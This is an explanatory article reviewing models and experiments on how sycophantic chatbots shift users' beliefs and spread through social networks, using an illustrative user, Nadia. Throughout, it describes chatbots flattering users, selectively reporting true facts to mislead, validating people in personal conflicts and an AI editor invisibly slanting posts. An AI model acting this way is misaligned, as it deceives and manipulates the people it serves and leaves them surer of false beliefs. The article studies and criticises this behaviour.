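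A chatbot that reports only true facts can still mislead people by choosing which facts to report. If Nadia says the sale happened, a fully sycophantic factual chatbot can support her whenever at least one of its two facts suggests it did, which is 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would support her 40% of the time. If she says there was no sale, the sycophantic factual chatbot can support her 84% of the time.

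So while Nadia is undecided, and as likely to state one view as the other, the replies still favour the truth on average. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the sale, they favour the false belief. Three more replies for the sale than against it are enough to take her past that point. In an illustrative calculation from these numbers, her chance of ever reaching 99% certainty in the false belief is about 15%. That is far below the 50% for a chatbot that invents facts, but about 20 times the risk with an impartial one.

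The informed user does better because she can compare the chatbot's replies with what she just said. If the chatbot supports the idea of a sale whenever she suspects one and denies it whenever she doesn't, she soon learns to ignore the chatbot. This is why her risk declines when the chatbot is very sycophantic. But without a reliable source she doesn't learn the truth either, and her belief stays close to 50%. Chandra and colleagues suspect that carefully chosen facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy than invented ones, which would explain why the factual chatbot is more dangerous for her.

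Her risk is still small. By the rules of probability, someone who starts undecided and has an accurate picture of the possible chatbots can't wrongly become 99% sure more than about 1% of the time, averaged over those possibilities. The paper's title is a little misleading, because the high rates occur for a user who reasons perfectly from a false picture of her chatbot, which most people wouldn't call ideal. Chandra and colleagues respond that small increases matter at this scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

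The model doesn't include Nadia's friends, but the same arithmetic shows how hard it would be for one of them to undo the damage. Suppose she has received 12 more replies for the sale than against it. To return to 50%, she needs to hear 12 more facts against the sale than for it. If an honest friend's facts point to the truth three-fifths of the time, every five facts include, on average, three against the sale and two for it. That is a net gain of one, so the friend would need about 60 facts.

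### More certain and no closer to the truth

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths prove a result about a less blatantly agreeable chatbot, which draws its evidence as if the user's hypothesis were true. Some of that evidence will still count against the hypothesis.

Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h. The user states one hypothesis, h\*, chosen in proportion to that belief, and the chatbot draws a piece of evidence, d, from the evidence that h\* predicts. The overall chance of seeing d is then

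p(d) = Σ p(d | h\*) p(h\*)

with the sum taken over every hypothesis the user might state. Bayes' rule turns the user's belief into p(d | h) p(h) / p(d). To get the average new belief, multiply this by the chance of each d and add up the results. The two p(d) terms cancel, which leaves

average new belief in h = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

So on average, users believe after the conversation exactly what they believed before it. The truth doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation.

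Suppose Nadia is 70% sure of the secret sale and the evidence is as strong as before. The chance that the next reply supports the sale is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. If it does, her confidence rises to 78%. Otherwise, her confidence falls to 61%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 70%.

But individual beliefs move apart. If 100 people who are each 70% sure talk to this chatbot for long enough, about 70 become certain that the sale happened and 30 become certain that it didn't, whether or not there was a sale. With an unbiased source, nearly all of them would come to believe the truth. A survey of the average belief would show no change, even though everyone had gone from fairly unsure to certain.

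Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a version of a classic puzzle. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Over three rounds, people stated a guess, rated how sure they were from 0 to 100, and received three more numbers from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2", and numbers like 8, 10, 12 seem to confirm it.

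| How the chatbot chose its numbers | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | -56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly surer of themselves, and they found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random examples. A chatbot told to confirm people's guesses had about the same effect. In another group, whose chatbot was told to make people feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found the rule.

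The large difference in confidence between people who used the confirming chatbot and those who used the contradicting one can't plausibly be due to chance, but the difference in how often they found the rule (8.4% against 14.1%) could be. Random examples clearly helped, yet about 70% of the people who saw them still missed the rule, so many had learned only that their guess was wrong. People in that group were also the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), which makes their confidence harder to compare with that of the other groups.

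The task was also short and abstract, with a median time of 5.4 minutes, and nobody had a view of their own at stake. The experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot can behave like the one in the proof, but it can't show how strongly someone would respond on a question they had argued about for years.

### Can users subtract the slant?

Both models depend on users taking the chatbot's replies at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann object that people who expect a chatbot to flatter them can allow for it. They suggest this may be why a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together in their experiment.

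In the theoretical appendix to their paper, Conlon and Schwardmann describe two users who lean in opposite directions and ask the same chatbot. The chatbot has an honest estimate of the best answer, but it shifts its message towards each user's side by a certain slant. The users can't see the slant. They subtract the amount they expect and average what is left with their own view. If k is the weight they give the advice, then

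change in the gap between them = k × [2 × (actual slant - expected slant) - original gap]

Suppose Nadia is at 0.4, an opponent of the closure is at -0.4, the chatbot's honest estimate is 0.1 and k is 0.5.

| Actual slant | Slant they expect | Nadia | Opponent | Gap (0.80 at first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | -0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.35 | -0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | -0.40 | 0.90 |

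When the two users expect the right amount of slant, they end up exactly where an honest adviser would have left them. Only unexpected slant distorts their views, and it drives them apart only if it is more than half the original gap, which is 0.4 here. With less than that, two completely naive users still move closer together, though not as close as they should.

This argument is worth taking seriously because it explains how a measurably sycophantic chatbot can still make its users' views more moderate. It also fits Conlon and Schwardmann's data, in which the views of people who used AI less often converged less. Infrequent users may not have learned what slant to expect, though they could also differ from frequent users in other ways.

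However, the argument assumes that the chatbot adds its slant to an honest estimate, so users can correct for the slant and recover the estimate. If the chatbot invents whatever confirms the user's view, there is no honest estimate to recover. A user who realizes this avoids false certainty, like the informed user in the simulations, but learns nothing from the chatbot's replies.

Users can correct for a chatbot's selection of true facts, but the right correction depends on whether it agrees or disagrees with them. Suppose Nadia knows that her chatbot is factual and always supports her if it can. When she says the sale happened and it agrees, she should multiply her odds by 1.31 instead of 1.5. If it disagrees, she should conclude that both of its facts pointed the other way and count that reply as two ordinary disagreements. Few people are likely to make these adjustments in their heads.

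In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users also give advice less weight the more its slant varies, so a chatbot that flatters unpredictably is less useful even to people who judge its average slant correctly. If Nadia's own uncertainty is as large as the chatbot's, she gives its advice a weight of one-half. If variation in the slant adds an equal amount of uncertainty, the weight drops to one-third.

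### Do people discount agreement in practice?

Some users notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described detecting flattery by offering the chatbot business ideas they knew to be bad, asking the same question in different ways, and comparing its answers with books, searches and other chatbots. Many then trusted the chatbot less. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out the affirmation.

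These people cared enough to write about the problem, so they probably notice more than most. Many of the signs they mention, such as constant superlatives, are signs of open praise and may be missing from a one-sided list of true facts.

Noticing the flattery may not be enough to protect a user, either. Chandra and colleagues point to Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks. Chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of flattering them, but their delusions continued to grow.

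Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether people can discount a chatbot's agreement when warned to expect it. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation that said the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For others, the banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

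Both groups trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective than people who saw no banner did. But they were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to make amends. If they had corrected for the chatbot's slant, they should have been less convinced that they were right.

The title slightly overstates what the data can support. The warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by a statistically significant 0.11 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.08 and 0.09, but those effects were not statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that mattered, and their results for this belief can't rule out an effect of that size. Every participant also talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show what fraction of its influence the warnings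 removed. The results do make it seem unlikely that the warnings greatly reduced people's certainty.

Warnings work much better against a chatbot that argues with its user. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with chatbots instructed to change their minds. The chatbot always argued against the participant's view, except when that view was near the middle of the scale. Without a warning, people moved about 8 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position. A short notice that AI models can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut this movement by about 48%.

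So people can resist one-sided information when they are told to expect it, but they don't seem to do it by subtracting a known slant. In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue. They would need to know this to subtract the slant, but learning it made no detectable difference. Participants who weren't told may have worked out the direction within a message or two, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the warning made people generally more resistant.

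The two sets of experiments differ in the direction of the argument, the topic (personal conflicts in one, politics in the other) and the wording of the warnings. But they fit the idea that people discount slanted information more readily when it goes against them. If that is right, a general warning about chatbots would make Nadia harder to persuade when a chatbot opposes her and would do little when it agrees, so her view would become more stable without being better tested.

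## What happens to friends and to the wider network?

So far Nadia's friends have influenced her without being influenced in return. Real friends respond to what she tells them, so a chatbot that only Nadia uses can shift the views of everyone around her. The size of the shift depends mostly on whether anyone in the circle holds a view that the others don't influence.

### A circle that moves

Suppose all five friends start at 0.1 and Nadia starts at 0.4. In each round, every friend moves to the plain average of the six people's opinions. Nadia averages the same six opinions together with five chatbot messages, each 0.2 further in favour than her current view. Nobody has an anchor. (All the numbers about Nadia's circle are again illustrations.) If f is the friends' opinion and x is Nadia's, then

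next f = (5f + x) / 6

next x = [x + 5f + 5(x + 0.2)] / 11

Subtracting the first line from the second gives a rule for the gap between them, d = x - f:

next d = (25d + 6) / 66

The gap between Nadia and her friends settles at 6/41, or about 0.15, but they all keep moving until they reach 1. In each round the friends move a sixth of the gap towards Nadia, which is 0.024, and the chatbot moves her ahead by the same amount. After 11 rounds the friends are at 0.41, past the point where Nadia began. After 20 they are at 0.63 and she is at 0.78. When her friends' beliefs were fixed, the same five messages left her at 0.30.

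Disagreement within the circle halves, from 0.30 to 0.15, so anyone who measured only that would miss the drift. It also takes a larger AI share to detach Nadia from friends who follow her. With a confidence bound of 0.4, the share has to pass 0.78, compared with two-thirds when her friends' views stay fixed.

A mirroring chatbot causes no drift, but it gives Nadia more influence over the opinion her circle settles on. Without the chatbot, the six people settle at 0.15, and each starting opinion counts for a sixth. With it, Nadia's opinion moves less in each round, so her starting opinion counts for 27% and the group settles at 0.18.

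Anchors stop the drift, but it matters who has them.

| Who has an anchor | Where Nadia settles | Where her friends settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| Only Nadia (0.4, with weight 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| All five friends (0.1, with weight 0.2) | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Nadia and all five friends | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| One friend, who never moves from 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.27 (the other four) |

Friends with no views of their own end up with the same belief as Nadia. One completely stubborn friend limits her drift about as much as five mildly anchored ones. If everyone has an anchor and there is no chatbot, Nadia settles at 0.20 and her friends at 0.14. Compared with those values, the chatbot moves Nadia by 0.22 and each friend by 0.09, even though her friends never use it.

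Real groups seem to be closer to the anchored rows. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had 2,788 Americans discuss disputed topics in groups of four, with each person chatting to the other three in turn. In the groups set aside for testing, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by an average of only 0.10 points on a six-point scale. If people had averaged one another's opinions as Nadia's unanchored friends do, nearly all the disagreement would have disappeared. But the participants were strangers who talked for less than half an hour, while friends can talk over many years.

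### Friends inside and outside the loop

In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh and colleagues join a chatbot's feedback to influence from neighbours. H is again the log-odds of a false belief, such as the secret car park sale, a is the loop gain, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates of drift towards the false and the true belief. Leaving out random noise, the belief of person i changes at the rate

dHᵢ/dt = aHᵢ - R(Hᵢ) - E + J Σⱼ (Hⱼ - Hᵢ)

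R(H) = (r₂ - r₁)(1 + cosh H) + (r₁ + r₂) sinh H

R is the pull back towards the person's usual view, E is the force of outside evidence, and J is the influence of each neighbour j.

A few people, the "teachers", ignore their neighbours and become steadily surer of the truth. Their log-odds at time t are H_A(t) = H_A(0) - vt, where v is how fast they learn. Ghosh and colleagues place the teachers at the best-connected points in the network.

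To get one equation for the whole network, they assume that everyone except the teachers stays close to a common average, M. The influence of ordinary neighbours then cancels out, since each is pulling towards a point where the others already are. This leaves the drift equation

dM/dt = (a - K)M - R(M) - E + K·H_A(t)

where K is J times the average number of neighbours times the share of all connections that lead to teachers.

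The term (a - K) is the chatbot's effective gain, and only neighbours outside the loop reduce it. If Nadia suspects a secret sale and has ten friends who share her suspicion and discuss it with their own agreeable chatbots, those friends do not reduce the gain. A friend who stays undecided lowers it as much as an expert does, though the expert also pulls her towards the truth. The exact cancellation assumes a common average, so a friend whose own chatbot had convinced him that there was no sale would still pull Nadia back.

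Well-connected teachers matter because K counts connections rather than people. In a random network, 1% of people have about 1% of the connections. In a network with a few large hubs, like those Ghosh and colleagues simulate, the best-connected 1% have about a tenth of the connections, according to their formula.

Whether the network can get stuck depends on the constant

C = (a - K) / (2√(r₁r₂))

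If C is below 1, there is a single resting point and the average moves smoothly as the teachers learn. If C is above 1, there can be a second resting point, so people can stay convinced of the false belief while the teachers move away from it. At the tipping time, t_c, the false resting point disappears and the average slides towards the truth. When people lean neither way (r₁ = r₂ = r) and have no other evidence, the paper's formula reduces to

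t_c = {2r[C·arccosh(C) - √(C² - 1)] + K·H_A(0)} / (Kv)

For example, with r = 0.5, K = 0.12, v = 0.2 and teachers who start undecided, the tipping time (in unspecified units) is 0.9 for a loop gain of 1.2, about 9 for a gain of 1.5 and about 31 for a gain of 2. With a gain of 2, doubling the speed at which teachers learn halves the time to 16. Doubling their share of connections instead cuts it to 13, because teachers then have more influence and the loop is weaker.

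Ghosh and colleagues ask whether teachers should have more connections or learn faster, if their share of connections times their speed is fixed. They favour a few fast learners at the largest hubs. This works better only if the teachers start out more convinced of the falsehood than the average person is at the tipping point. In the illustration, undecided teachers do better with more connections and less speed (13 against 16), while teachers who start 88% sure of the false belief do better with fewer connections and more speed (23 against 21).

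The rescue also depends on the teachers' certainty growing without limit. With a gain of 2, the false resting point disappears only once they are 99.8% sure of the truth. If their certainty stopped at 99%, the false resting point would never disappear.

Another problem is that the published default values appear to rule out a tipping point in the simulations of a network trapped in delusion. Ghosh and colleagues state that a tipping point requires C to be at least 1, and their single-user model has the same threshold when there are no teachers. The defaults for the network simulations include a loop gain of 1.0 and rates of 0.8 and 0.4, which make C about 0.88 without teachers and lower with them. The network therefore appears to have only one resting point.

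With the default evidence strength of 0.5, the drift equation puts that point at 77% certainty of the false belief, compared with 56% without the chatbot. People end up there because the defaults make them lean towards the falsehood and the chatbot makes them lean further. Teachers would then gradually draw them away. The paper's plot of tipping times against C presumably used other values.

In that plot, the formula agrees well with simulations of random and hub-heavy networks. It agrees less well with simulations of clustered networks, where a person's neighbours also know one another, as Nadia's friends do. The simulations use the same equations as the theory, so the agreement supports the mathematical shortcut but can't show that people behave this way.

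### An AI in the middle of the conversation

AI can also reach Nadia's friends by changing the words people exchange. This is the case Tsirtsis and colleagues study, in which an AI edits or explains people's posts. If someone holds opinion x, others see

y = cx + (1 - c)ν

where c is the slope described earlier (between 0 and 1) and ν is the fixed opinion of the "invisible neighbour", which the AI treats as neutral.

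A small edit can have a large effect because people respond to edited views, and the AI then edits their responses. If everyone has the same anchor weight λ and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in the average opinion is the average shift from a single edit multiplied by

(1 - λ) / [λ + (1 - λ)(1 - c)]

In Nadia's original circle, the friends range from 0.6 to -0.5 and the average of all six people is 0.15. If these opinions are also their anchors, with weight 0.2, c is 0.8, and the AI treats 0.6 as neutral, then one edit raises the average by 0.09. The multiplier is 2.2, so the average eventually rises by 0.20, to 0.35.

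Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using edits that one of Google's Gemma models had made to real posts. On abortion, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the shift from a single edit. It was largest when the public was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. The researchers assumed that users who adopt the AI always publish its version, and that readers take that version as the writer's opinion.

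A company can influence ν, perhaps without meaning to. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses the chatbot Grok, on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-choice posts 35% of the time and pro-life posts more than half the time. The researchers traced the difference to one line in X's instructions, about "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, they found no significant bias. Grok also supported posts on both sides more often than it opposed them, so it had both a fixed leaning and some agreeableness.

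A shared editor and a personal chatbot have different effects on the same six people. In this illustration, everyone keeps an anchor weight of 0.2 and gives the six people's opinions equal weight.

| What the AI does | Average opinion | Gap between the keenest friend and the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Edits everything people say (c = 0.8, ν = 0.6) | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Mirrors each person privately (AI share 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.37 |
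| Amplifies each person privately (AI share 0.5, g = 1.2) | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Private mirroring returns each person to their own anchor, which widens the differences between people without changing the average opinion. A poll that reported only the average would therefore not show this effect. It would show the effect of the shared editor, which moves everyone in the same direction and keeps the differences between them the same.

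In the study by Li and colleagues, people ignored a chatbot with one fixed opinion if its view was too far from theirs. The shared editor resembles that chatbot, but it is harder to ignore because it is invisible to Nadia and its opinion reaches her in her friends' words.

### Experiments with people and AI together

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that put people and AI agents in the same network, a grid of 25 positions. Each position started with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. At each step, a new participant saw the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. After eight steps, the researchers measured polarization as the variance of the statements'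 scores, which could be -1, 0 or 1.

Polarization began at about 0.99. It ended at 0.45 with 200 people, at an average of 0.36 with Grok alone, and at 0.20 with equal numbers of both. In the mixed network, statements against the claim disappeared. These results don't establish that AI helps people agree, because Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each, and they call the results preliminary. They ran the Grok network 21 times, and the published interval implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 difference between the human and mixed networks.

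The task also asked people what the group would accept, which may differ from what they believed. When the researchers told Grok to give its own opinion instead, its final polarization rose from 0.36 to 0.57. Grok spoke to everyone in this network, so the experiment resembles the shared editor more than Nadia's private chatbot.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her situation. The researchers had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The chatbot, which ran on the old GPT-3.5, either supported whatever the participant argued, opposed it, or gave a point on each side.

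| Chatbot | Changed their stated position after the chatbot | Turns expressing agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 31% (9 of 29) | 39% |
| Opposing | 59% (16 of 27) | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 33% (9 of 27) | 49% |

About as many people kept their original position with the reinforcing chatbot as with the balanced one. The opposing chatbot changed more people's minds than the balanced one. The paper's summary table also reports a significant difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots, but its text reports none, and a test on the counts supports the text (p ≈ 0.06).

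The second column is more surprising, because people who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot were the most agreeable afterwards, and significantly more so than people who had faced the opposing chatbot. If agreement from a chatbot made people impatient with disagreement, they should have been the least agreeable. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, because the test treats 502 turns as independent when they came from only 83 people. Song and colleagues suggest that people picked up the chatbot's manner.

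Saying "good point" more often also doesn't mean that Nadia would be easier to persuade. Participants in the study were talking to a research assistant whose script was to disagree at first and then work towards a consensus, which few sceptical friends would set out to do. The script also meant that participants couldn't really change the assistant's mind, so the study can't test whether chatbot users persuade their friends to adopt their views.

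### Can language models stand in for the friends?

Testing the moving circle properly would require following groups of friends for months. Some researchers instead have language models play the people and talk to one another, which is quick and cheap. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model discuss a fictional man called Noah for 20 rounds. Copies of DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's averaging rule almost perfectly.

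This is poor evidence that people average. The study had no human participants, and its instructions to the models included "Combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which nearly describes the rule. The models' estimated anchor weights were between 0.02 and 0.18, so they gave little weight to their starting views. A circle of such agents would drift much more easily than one of stubborn people.

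Simulations that use language models in place of people can be misleading. Chuang and colleagues compared groups of people with groups of language models given the same profiles and starting opinions. In groups played by a small Llama model, the spread of private opinions shrank by 0.34 points, more than three times as much as in the human groups. Training the model on human conversations reduced this to 0.06 points, slightly less than in the human groups, but such training requires the kind of human data that the simulations are supposed to replace.

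Newer models have problems too. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six, including versions of GPT-6. In the main model's discussions, 35% to 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds. These changes may not reflect persuasion, because in five of the six models the groups ended with nearly the same split when the agents couldn't see one another's messages.

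Jang and colleagues then recreated a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among real panel members who took a side, support for building barely moved during three days of discussion, from 59.3% to 59.2%. All six simulations ended with a majority against building. The simulated discussions were much thinner than the real ones, which had experts and moderators, but in five of the six cases the models had failed to reproduce the panel's starting opinions before any discussion.

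The errors don't all point the same way, so researchers can't simply correct for them. Chuang and colleagues found that their untrained model responded too strongly to its partners, while Jang and colleagues found that agents discounted an argument when it came from a fellow participant. When the same argument was labeled as the agent's own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% of agents switched sides. This effect would badly distort a simulation of an agreeable chatbot, whose replies mostly repeat the user's own opinion.

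## What does one conversation with an agreeable chatbot do to people's views?

After one conversation with a chatbot told to agree with them, people hold slightly more extreme political views and are rather more certain of them. Ordinary chatbots also tend to take the user's side, but there is little evidence that they make people more extreme. On practical decisions, an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The results depend heavily on what researchers compared the agreeable chatbot with, which ranged from no conversation to open criticism.

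### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, as Hedrih describes it, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. One group used the chatbot without special instructions. The researchers told it to validate participants' views in a second group and to question those views in a third. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

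The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, dropped the chatbot that had no instructions and tested whether facts or validation caused the effect.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, people whose chatbot agreed with them became more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04. People whose chatbot disagreed became less extreme by 2.28 points and also less certain. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

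These are small changes. If a completely extreme opinion counts as 100 points, an increase of 2.68 would take Nadia from 0.40 to about 0.43. (This and the other calculations about Nadia are illustrations.)

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts when they agreed or disagreed, and others didn't. The agreeing chatbot left people more extreme than the disagreeing one when both gave facts, but there was no difference when neither did. This is hard to explain if people respond to positions alone. Under both averaging and directional updating, hearing agreement should leave people more extreme than hearing disagreement, even without facts. The result fits the argument-exchange model better, because in that model only reasons change people's views.

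In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used milder topics: content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each of 200 people discussed all three with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, an objective version instructed to judge claims on their merits, and two versions instructed to agree, one more strongly than the other. On a published test, the ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, the objective one 54.8% and the most agreeable one 89.5%.

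Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. With roughly 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on gun control. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the ordinary version may have raised confidence or left it unchanged.

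In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot posing as a supporter of their own party or the other one. The chatbot either agreed or disagreed with them. Neither agreement nor disagreement measurably changed people's own positions. They had little room to become more extreme, since they were rating a summary of their own view and most probably began near the top of the scale. Disagreement didn't make them more moderate, though they had plenty of room to move in that direction.

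The conversations did change how people saw the other party. People who had talked to an opponent who agreed with them placed the other party about 11 points closer to their own position than people who had talked to an ally who agreed. The difference was no longer significant in a follow-up at least four weeks later.

### Practical decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions instead of attitudes. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing $3 with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants read about each task, reported which way they were leaning, and then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, in either a standard version or one instructed to help people feel confident about their leaning. Everyone did some tasks with each version and some without a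 chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user | none given | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The standard chatbot gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments, yet it closed about a fifth of the gap between the two sides' views. Both sides moved by similar amounts, 0.11 and 0.10 standard deviations. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was at least marginally significant in only ten.

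The more sycophantic version closed significantly less of the gap than the standard one. Its effect of 0.03 standard deviations could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error rules out more than a slight widening of the gap. So the extra sycophancy pushed people apart only enough to cancel the convergence seen with the standard version.

On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the standard chatbot came closer to it by 0.12 standard deviations. This suggests that the chatbot didn't narrow the gap merely by making people's answers more random. Random answers could also narrow the gap, because they tend to move away from the ends of a scale, but they wouldn't be more accurate.

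People also became more confident that they had made the best decision, both on tasks with a correct answer and on matters of preference, while their choices became less extreme than they would have been without the chatbot. Some of the extra confidence on the factual tasks was deserved. But in the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, users of an ordinary chatbot grew more confident while rarely finding the right answer.

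Most experts didn't expect the convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices further apart, and only 10% expected a convergence as large as the real one. Only 2.4% predicted both that the standard chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy would work against this.

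The survey may exaggerate how wrong the experts were. They answered questions about sycophancy just before making their predictions, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that this could have made the experts expect more divergence.

### Being in the right

Cheng and colleagues found the largest effects. They ran three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

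On a seven-point scale, people the chatbot agreed with felt more in the right than other participants did, by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined disputes and 1.03 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.34 and 1.04 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those the chatbot had agreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

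A higher score for feeling in the right could mean that people judged themselves more kindly or that they were surer of the same judgement. More importantly, the experiments only compared agreement with disapproval, and had no group with a neutral chatbot or with no chatbot at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval. But without either group, the experiments can't show whether agreement raised people's opinion of their own behaviour, disapproval lowered it, or both.

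Cheng and colleagues give each difference both in points and as a percentage of the disapproval group's average, so readers can calculate the averages.

| Experiment | Felt in the right after agreement | Felt in the right after disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Real conflict | 5.2 | 4.2 |

After agreement, people had nearly the same opinion of their own behaviour in each experiment. The effect was smaller in the real conflicts because disapproval left people with a higher opinion of their behaviour there. The disputes differed between experiments, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that disapproval accounted for much of the effect.

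Ibrahim and colleagues provide better evidence for the same point, because they compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the agreeable chatbot were no worse at seeing the other person's side and no quicker to blame that person than users of the neutral one. In the three-week trial, they also felt no more certain after their conversations than users of the neutral chatbot, but they felt more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them.

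If disapproval is what changes people's minds, an agreeable chatbot may do harm mainly by keeping people from hearing criticism. In that case, Cheng and colleagues' comparison is the right one for people whose friends would have told them they were wrong, but it overstates the harm for people whose friends would have sided with them anyway.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether it matters if people think a reply comes from a person or an AI. In the second experiment with imagined disputes, an AI wrote every reply, but some participants were told that a person had written it. Those participants trusted the writer more and rated the reply more highly. But the supposed source did not significantly affect how much the reply changed people's judgement of themselves or their willingness to make amends.

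This suggests that r, the weight of a chatbot's word relative to a person's, might be close to 1 when the person is a stranger giving written advice. A friend who knows both sides of the dispute could carry much more weight.

### When the chatbot gives way

A chatbot can be agreeable even if it starts by disagreeing. Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, tracked the opinions of both user and chatbot in an experiment with 266 people and 50 disputed topics. They instructed GPT-4o to argue against each participant's view for at least ten minutes. One version had no information about the participant, while another had their demographic details, a short self-description and the reasons for their opinion. A control group read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web.

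| | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in the chatbot's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | none possible |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, which is fairly large. However, this average counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who became more convinced of their original view and people who simply answered a little differently the second time. Arguing with a chatbot didn't change opinions significantly more than reading a page of text. Jiang and colleagues conclude that opinions barely shifted, which is true only in comparison with the control group.

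The shift was much clearer in the chatbot, which moved towards the user's view. The standard version and its user were an average of 3.5 points apart before the conversation and 1.7 points apart afterwards. In most conversations where the gap closed, the chatbot had moved further than the user. It moved about 0.6 on average on the scale from -1 to 1, so it usually ended up nearer neutral without changing sides.

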